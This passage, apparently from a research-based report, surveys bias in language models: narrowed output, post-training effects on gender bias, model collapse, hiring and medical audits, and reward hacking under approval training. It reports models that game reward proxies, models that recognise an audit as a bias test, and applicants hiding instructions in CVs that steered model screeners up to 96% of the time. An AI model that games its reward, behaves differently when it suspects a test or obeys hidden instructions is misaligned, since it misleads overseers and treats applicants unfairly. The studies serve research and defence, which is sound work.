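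Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers and was worth losing. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. In fiction, a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, though the finished models' stories were far more similar to one another. Their vocabulary was more varied, so a reader could easily miss how similar the plots were.

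Post-training doesn't always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is more varied than the text it should match. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found that post-training increased variety in Olmo 3, the model family that Karouzos and colleagues had studied. When asked for short life stories of workers, the models wrote clearly more varied stories about men after post-training. Stories about women gained much less variety after the first stage and showed no measurable gain after the later ones. The effect of post-training evidently depends on the kind of prompt and the person in it.

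Researchers also disagree about how alike different companies' models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that answers to open-ended questions were very similar, both within a single model and between models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that the earlier paper had used answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, since any two poems about time are more alike than a poem and a recipe. With a stricter baseline, much of the similarity disappeared but some remained.

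### Choosing the likeliest words

The program that runs a model can sharpen the model's probabilities once more. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5 this squares them, so a 70% probability of "she" becomes 84%, just as in the raters' example. At temperatures near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word.

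In practice, temperature has mattered less than we would expect from the arithmetic. Thaler and colleagues tried four ways of choosing words and many prompts, and these choices explained less than 3% of the variation in how often women appeared. But their lowest temperature was 0.7, and they never tested always choosing the most likely word.

Changing the temperature may have little effect on a model's output after post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts that called for an even spread over several options. More than 94% of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the models favoured one option so strongly that no temperature the companies allow could have restored the spread. A trainer who opens 20 separate chats and asks each for a fictional customer may therefore get almost the same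 customer 20 times.

### When post-training reduces or reverses a bias

For gender and jobs, researchers have found that post-training weakens the pretrained model's preferences, although the sharpening argument predicts that it strengthens them. In the Thaler study, training on worked examples lowered the imbalance index from 0.35 to 0.21, below that of the corpus. After a further stage of preference training, the index was 0.25, and this version of the model over-represented women in most occupations. The preferred answers in its training data were more evenly balanced between the sexes than the rejected ones, which may explain the shift.

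Gadhia and colleagues traced the change through the training stages of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They collected 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying anyone's sex, and used a second model to classify the main character's sex. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the pretrained model's odds after training on worked examples, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If half the pretrained model's characters had been female, a 3.14-fold increase in the odds would bring the share to 76%.

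The finished model gave women more than their share of the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. The pretrained version already did so for nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check, so this is mostly an extension of an existing tendency. The training examples don't explain it, because they contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associate the 15 occupations with men.

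The ranking of occupations hardly changed. Across all stages, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. A single average would make this model look biased towards women, even though its carpenters are still nearly all men. Anyone auditing a model for stereotypes needs the figure for each job as well as the overall figure.

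### Names and dialect in the prompt

So far the user has given no information about the person, but real documents contain plenty, such as a first name, a school or a turn of phrase. During pretraining the model learned what tends to appear near such cues, so they shift its probabilities even when the user never mentions sex or race.

*What's in a Name?* tested ChatGPT's recommendation letters for gender bias. Letters for men and women differed significantly in nearly every category of language the researchers measured, but the direction of the differences depended on the prompt. For the most neutral pair of prompts, only 16 of 28 differences followed the usual stereotype. A user therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it always favours men.

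Dialect is a subtler cue. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English without any mention of race. (The next section covers the effects of such cues on hiring, medical and other decisions.)

### Why direct questions miss it

A model can pass a test that asks about prejudice and still respond to these cues. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three standard tests. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how closely people connect a group with a quality, and GPT-4 showed stereotyped associations.

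*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* ran a similar word test 12,000 times across several models, with medical subjects. The average score was 0.38, where 0 means no bias. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45 and Qwen3-0.6B, a far smaller model, scored 0.22, so more capable models may learn the associations better.

Post-training can remove prejudiced statements but leave the associations behind them in place. A plausible reason is that raters can't see those associations in a single response. If someone asks whether women make worse engineers, raters easily recognize a prejudiced answer and mark it down. But they have no reason to object to a letter that calls Emily "warm". The bias appears only in comparison with the letter the model would have written for Michael, which they never see.

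Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for those associations inside several open models. They found a pattern of internal activity that represents the model's estimate of the user's expertise, and confirmed that changing this pattern altered the models' behaviour in question answering and in a hiring task. Gender, race and social class shifted the estimate even where the models' outputs showed no difference between groups. The intervention shows that the hidden association can affect an answer, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

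Reasoning before answering may help. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduced implicit social bias for some models and associations, but not all.

### Model output as training data

People publish model-written text, and developers collect it to train later models. If a pattern makes up 70% of a model's training text but 84% of its output, a successor trained on that output could be more lopsided still. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews the mathematics. If model output replaces all the old data in each round of training, variety shrinks towards zero, whatever the model's size. If developers add the output to their existing human text, the process can remain stable. Current practice is closer to the second case because developers have kept their older corpora.

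In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a model with half a billion parameters on its own output. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words, trained it on the results, and repeated this five times. After each round they measured how much its ability to recognise a person's profession differed between men and women.

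That gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds, while the model kept getting better at predicting its own training text. Some improvement was to be expected, because model-written text is easier to predict. A developer who tracked only this measure would have seen progress, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%, which would have shown that something was wrong. In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, almost where it began.

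Roe, Sanderson and colleagues found even less amplification in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and trained each new generation on the previous one's output. In 270 runs with ordinary documents, the trait grew clearly stronger in only 12. When it did, the text usually became incoherent. One model trained on chat replies eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

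Preference training was the exception. When Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers, the traits reliably grew. The effect mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. Continuing to train the same model is the risky approach, and it resembles repeatedly updating a company's chatbot according to what its users like. These experiments used small models and artificial traits, and no one has yet measured how the loop through training data affects a commercial model.

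### People who absorb a model's bias

A bias can also pass through the people who use a model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as sadder.

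Training two more networks showed where the extra bias came from. The first, trained on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", reproduced the 3 points. The second, trained on random labels with the same tilt, classified every group as sad. Since the faces were no help in predicting random labels, it was right most often when it always gave the more common answer, like the program that writes "she" for every nurse. Amplification was therefore greatest where the human judgements were least consistent.

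Another 50 people then did the task with the biased network. For each group, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9% of the groups sad. In their first answers during the sessions, they called 56.3% sad on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave each of these answers before seeing the network's, so they had learned its bias and were applying it themselves.

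People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who worked with the network. Both the network's bias and the label "AI" contributed to the effect. When the researchers presented the network as another person, participants still became more biased, but less so.

A later experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes, then viewed sets of the generated pictures for a second and a half each. After viewing them, participants chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

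The experiments tested how bias passes from people to a machine and back to people. The researchers did not train another network on the newly biased answers, so the full loop is an inference. They also did not test how long the effect lasts, and the main experiments did not use a language model. The closest evidence for text is Padmakumar and He's 2024 finding that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less diverse content.

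The influence can also help. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, even though they answered before seeing its estimate. A biased algorithm influenced participants just as strongly, but they believed it had affected them less.

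## Bias measured in hiring, medicine and other decisions

A skewed association does the most harm when it changes a decision about someone. Researchers measure this with the correspondence experiment, or paired audit, which economists developed to study human employers. They put different names on two copies of a CV and keep everything else the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the name or from chance. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with such CVs, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

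With a language model, thousands of repetitions cost little. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real US job postings. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Fourteen models played the hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each profile. Most pairs got the same answer twice, so only the split pairs carry information. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, only the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap in callbacks is therefore

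(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would divide about evenly. An imbalance this large would almost never occur by chance.

Companies that audit their own tools usually calculate an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool is biased, because it compares real applicants, who may differ in experience. A paired audit rules out such differences but tests only the cue that the researchers change.

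### How a cut-off magnifies a small gap

Employers usually invite the applicants who score above some cut-off. Suppose two equally qualified groups of the same size apply, and a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. The model gives one group 2 points more on average.

| Share of all applicants who pass | Favoured group | Other group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
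| 50% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 0.54 |

The model's bias is 2 points in every row, but few applicants score near the top, so when the cutoff is high the same shift moves a larger proportion of them across it. The same tool could satisfy the four-fifths rule for an employer who interviews half the applicants and fail it badly for one who interviews one in fifty.

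Measured gaps tend to be smaller than this. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more than equally qualified white men, white women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. At a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, the chance of passing was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, 1.4 points higher for white women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. These gaps are well within the four-fifths rule, but they would affect many people if large employers all used the same model.

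A one-point difference in score can also decide which candidate ranks first. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 versions of a CV for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. All 41 had the same qualifications and no name. Forty of them also listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, each set typical of a particular sex and ethnic group. A screener that ignored those details would give all 41 the same score, so every group would be among the top scorers for every job. On average across 18 models, a given group had a version among the top scorers for only about 30% of the jobs.

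### What the hiring studies found

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports the strongest preference for white names. Wilson and Caliskan simulated the search step of a recruitment system with three embedding models, which retrieval systems use to match texts by meaning. For each of 571 job descriptions, they selected the 10% of CVs closest in meaning. White-associated names had the higher selection rate in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the higher rate in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names were never selected at a higher rate than white men's.

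These percentages are shares of tests and don't measure the size of the gap, so they aren't comparable with a difference in callbacks. The researchers also tried to mirror the US population by choosing white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large training corpus as the Black men's names, so some of the preference may be for more common names.

Chat models mostly favour women in hiring decisions. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model chose the candidate it judged better, then chose again with the names swapped. The models chose the candidate with a woman's name in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions, and every model favoured women's names. Adding a line stating the candidate's sex raised this to 58.9%. The preference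 was stronger in professions where more women work, so a stereotype about jobs may have added to a general preference for women.

The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than the candidates' sex did. The models chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models showed this preference. When the models scored one CV at a time, the difference between men's and women's scores became negligible.

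For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel, Tambe and colleagues obtained the CVs and interview transcripts of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in Texas. They changed the names, titles and pronouns to signal a particular race and sex, and confirmed that most of the eight models read the signals as intended. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In a later version with 11 models, the differences were often just a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the Wharton School, where Tambe works.

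In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had gaps close to zero for both race and sex.

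Other audits from 2026 also found little bias linked to names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models with names that signalled race, ethnicity and Indian caste and found little or no effect, though the order in which two CVs appeared significantly changed which one the models chose. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports very small effects of race and sex in three current models.

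### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different generations of models. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) compared successive versions of 12 models from 2023 and 2024. The first LLaMA model showed sex bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80%, while its later versions showed almost none. But four teams tested GPT-3.5 and got different results, so model generation can't be the whole explanation.

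| Study | Task | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to one short profile | Favours white names and men |
| VoxDev | Score a CV from 0 to 100 | Favours women, penalises Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a real application from 1 to 5 | Favours women and ethnic minorities |
| Iso and colleagues | Score the match with a job from 1 to 10 | No clear bias by sex or race |

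OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may account for some of the spread. The applicants, the jobs and the form of the answer also differed. When a model must choose between two near-identical CVs, a slight preference can decide the outcome, but the same preference may disappear in rounding when the model rates each CV on a ten-point scale.

Measured bias also depends on which cue signals a candidate's group. Iso and colleagues found that bias based on college persisted longer than bias based on names, and that LLaMA 3.1 showed college bias in 40% of occupations, twice the share in the previous version. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues used languages and hobbies instead of names. Models scored the versions typical of men above those typical of women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what one would expect from most audits based on women's names.

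How much a "no bias" result tells us also depends on whether the test could have detected bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five current models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. To check their method, they added artificial gaps to rankings of four patients. They measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. For hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty larger than about 0.05 places, which is less than the 0.11 places a candidate gained by being listed first.

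Vohra and Ravikiran also showed why an obvious audit can mislead. When four copies of an application differed only in the name, the models ranked them equal every time, which looks fair. But the models also ranked the copies equal when only a hobby differed, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a test of bias. The researchers therefore spread the names across applications of differing quality. The models then volunteered that the request was a test of bias only 2% of the time, and the main ranking results come from this disguised version.

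Deployed hiring tools use longer prompts than most audits do, and the added details may bring out a preference. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks added company descriptions and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Minimal But Conditional* describes a similar attempt to provoke bias a year later, using weaker candidates, looser prompts and mentions of "culture fit". The effects of race and sex stayed small, although the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status. A casual prompt also produced a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced. Newer models may be more robust, but the two studies used different materials, so their results are only loosely comparable.

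### Models that prefer CVs written by a model

Many applicants now write their CVs with the same models that employers use to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang asked whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common and removed the opening summary of about 70 words from each. They had a model write a new summary from the rest of the CV, then gave the same model only the original and new summaries, in random order, and had it choose the stronger one.

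After statistical controls for length, tone and other signs of quality, six of the nine models preferred their own summary to the person's by 67 to 82 percentage points. With a gap of 82 points, GPT-4o would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. A gap of 67 points is a split of about 83% to 17%. The three smallest models had much weaker preferences or none.

A model should choose the better-written summary, and no set of controls captures quality completely, so 18 people also judged samples from three of the models. Even where the judges preferred the human summary, the models consistently chose their own. When the models only polished an existing summary, as many applicants would ask them to, GPT-4o's gap fell from 82% to 49%.

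Part of what is called "self-preference" seems to be a preference for model-written prose in general, because GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Such a preference would put anyone who writes without a model's help at a disadvantage.

To estimate the effect on jobs, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, a model picked four finalists from ten CVs, five with human-written summaries and five with its own summaries of the same people. They report that applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and the car trade. However, their chart plots the model-written share of places minus the human-written share, so 60% means that model-written CVs took 80% of the places, four times as many as the human-written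 ones.

Two remedies reduced the preference. An instruction to ignore who wrote the text lowered it from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for LLaMA 3.3. A majority vote with two small models lowered it to 30% and 23%, respectively. The vote is less impressive than it looks, because adding two judges that chose at random would halve any preference of the third, along with its sensitivity to real differences between candidates.

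Applicants can try to influence a screener more directly by hiding instructions in the CV. Roy and colleagues found that the hidden instructions worked up to about 96% of the time. Clearly separating the CV from the employer's instructions in the prompt cut the success rate to below 6%.

### Medicine, lending and care records

Vohra and Ravikiran put the same set of names on credit files and emergency cases. The models approved 56% of the loans and escalated 36% of the patients, with no reliable difference between groups. But when the models ranked several cases, the test was less sensitive than in hiring and could have missed penalties of up to 0.13 places in the ranking for borrowers and 0.23 for patients. The study also used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

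Explicit labels have produced larger effects in medicine. Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the description of the patient's background. The models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income.

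The two studies' findings are compatible. A name is a weak hint about a patient's background, while "homeless" in the notes is hard to overlook, and the later study tested newer models. Real records often contain such labels, so a test based on names alone would be poor evidence that a triage tool is safe.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman had language models summarise the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in England, then switched each person's sex in the notes and compared the summaries. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and understated women's needs more often. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who reads only the summaries might offer a woman less help than a man with identical notes, without seeing anything wrong in either summary.

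Dialect can affect decisions too. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Hofmann and colleagues found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

### Recruiters who follow a biased model

Employers usually say that a person makes the final decision, but that helps only if the person can resist a biased recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 people who screened CVs alongside a simulated AI. With neutral recommendations or none, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

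*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled over 27 months in their ordinary work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a matching system suggested candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and the recruiter could check the suggestions or go straight to a manual search. The system's own lists were the least balanced between men and women. Lists from manual searches were more balanced, and the most balanced lists came from recruiters who checked the suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves.

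The Danish recruiters could add people the system had missed, which participants in the experiment could not. They also didn't see names, photographs or sex. But they decided for themselves when to use the suggestions, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. The system was also a specialised matching model, not a chat model. The study therefore supports an independent search after the model's list, but doesn't show that a human signature at the end of the process removes bias. (Why people accept a machine's output more generally is a question for the section on human checking.)

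### Which remedies work

Rozado tested the obvious remedy, removing names, by replacing them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and giving each label to equal numbers of men and women. The models then chose both sexes equally often. This was almost certain to happen because the CVs were synthetic and contained no other sign of sex. The labels weren't neutral either, since the models chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time.

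Real applications contain more clues to a candidate's race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the applications they used, but the impact ratios barely changed. Models could still infer race and sex from what remained. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found that a list of languages was enough to identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly. Hobbies and activities revealed a candidate's sex. An employer could delete these details too, but a language or a robotics club may be relevant to the job.

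*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared models on about 10,000 real job applications without names. For nine general-purpose models, the lowest impact ratio between racial groups ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. A hiring model from Eightfold, the researchers' employer, reached 0.96 and predicted recruiters' decisions more accurately. Differences between applicants may explain part of the gaps, and Eightfold sells the model that did best. Still, the comparison suggests a company can reduce group differences without giving up accuracy.

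Instructions meant to reduce bias have had mixed results. The request to ignore authorship reduced self-preference, but when Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, the differences by race and sex persisted. Asking models for reasons didn't reliably help. In the Singapore study, it slightly widened the average gap between the best- and worst-placed groups, though some models improved and others got worse. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often didn't match the justifications they gave, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a fair decision.

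Changing the model's internal activity has worked better in tests. Karvonen and Marks identified directions in that activity corresponding to race and sex, and neutralised them while the model read the application. In realistic settings where their anti-bias prompts had failed, this reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance on other tasks. Employers can use this method only if the model is open-weight or the supplier builds the method in.

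Order effects are easier to fix. The employer can have the model score each CV separately, or run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. Both methods remove the advantage of coming first, but not any preference the model has regardless of order.

### Audits and legal duties

US law makes employers responsible for discriminatory selection whether a person or a program does the selecting. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this law, said so in guidance published in 2022. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in January 2025, but Wilson and Caliskan point out that the law did not change.

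Software suppliers may also be liable for discrimination. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate the tools' impact ratios by race and sex, and to publish the results. The law doesn't require employers to fix disparities, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of only 19 audits published in the first six months. A 2025 comptroller's review found 17 cases of non-compliance, while the city had detected one.

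In April 2025, Wilson and Caliskan knew of only one other US jurisdiction with a comprehensive audit law, Colorado, whose law was due to take effect in 2026. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so they must undergo conformity assessments and continued monitoring. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office audited makers of recruitment software and issued nearly 300 recommendations.

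An audit of impact ratios by race and sex would miss several of the effects in this section, such as a screener favouring applicants who used the same chatbot or who came first in the list.

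## How training for approval produces flattery and padding

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said the model was wordy partly because raters preferred longer answers and training had exaggerated that preference. Flattery can arise in a similar way.

### From comparisons to a score

To turn raters' choices between answers into scores, developers use a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, it gives the probability that a rater chooses A:

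P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 73% of the time. The formula fits these choices best if the longer answer scores one point more, so the reward model learns to add a point for length.

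Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to raise this score. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the original, usually based on a measure of distance called the KL divergence. The divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours answers the original rarely gave.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the training score as a lossy compression of what people want. It combines accuracy, tone and safety into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer, but later the model moves towards answers unlike any the raters compared, and the scores for those answers are less reliable.

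### Which proxies can be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward.

In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy used to score the robot counts only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot can raise its score from 0 to 1 by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, while the true value falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because no change of plan can raise the score while lowering the true value.

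Safe proxies like this are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system may choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. A reward model fitted to a sample of human choices is unlikely to meet that standard. But under this definition a proxy is hackable if any harmful change exists, even one that training would not find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes that reward hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting model.

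### How quality rises and then falls

Finding the point where training starts to do harm requires many measurements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

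In one method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β how quickly it disappears. Both depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain changes like this:

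| Distance d | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. Between these points the model is over-optimised but still better than it was at the start. Beyond d = 10 it is worse than it was at the start, which meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β ln d), and the gain declined more slowly.

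Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping the training early, though this may depend on the settings.

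The fall in true reward suggests that the reward model consistently overrates certain kinds of answer, which strong optimisation then selects. If the model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, picking the highest-scoring answer would partly pick lucky noise, so the true reward would rise less than the score suggested, but it would keep rising.

Developers can't avoid the problem by skipping the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

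Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation adds risk but no gain. In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, and the formula closely fitted the best gains achieved with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. All three studies used a model as the standard of truth, so they are better evidence of how proxies fail in general than of when human approval fails.

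### Length and polish

Length is an easy feature for a reward model to learn, because longer answers often contain more information. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on length. This reproduced most of the improvement that preference training had made over training on worked examples, which means that much of the apparent improvement came from making answers longer.

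Model judges can also prefer longer answers, so a developer who uses one to check for padding may miss it. AlpacaEval is an automatic test with a model judge. Correcting its results for length raised their correlation with human votes on a public leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98.

Some reward models favor short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five reward models picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems when it was short and when it was long. One based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller type of language model, succeeded 84% of the time with long correct solutions and 50% with short ones. The other four did better with short ones. One of these, from the Allen Institute for AI, succeeded 81% of the time with short solutions and 56% with long ones. Developers may have overcorrected for padding, and a language model trained with such a reward model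 might leave out steps that a reader needs.

Padding wastes reading time and can also make answers less accurate. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research in which models trained on human feedback wrote long, unnecessary calculations for trivial problems and made more mistakes than with short, direct answers. A wrong figure is also harder to find in a ten-page memo that could have been two pages.

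Wang and colleagues group formatting, politeness and an authoritative tone with length. All four are easy to produce and tend to accompany good work in the raters' examples. A hesitant but accurate paragraph may then score below a confident one with a mistake, especially if the rater can't check the facts.

### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such unintended reward. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. A single "little goblin" was harmless, but mentions increased again with GPT-5.4.

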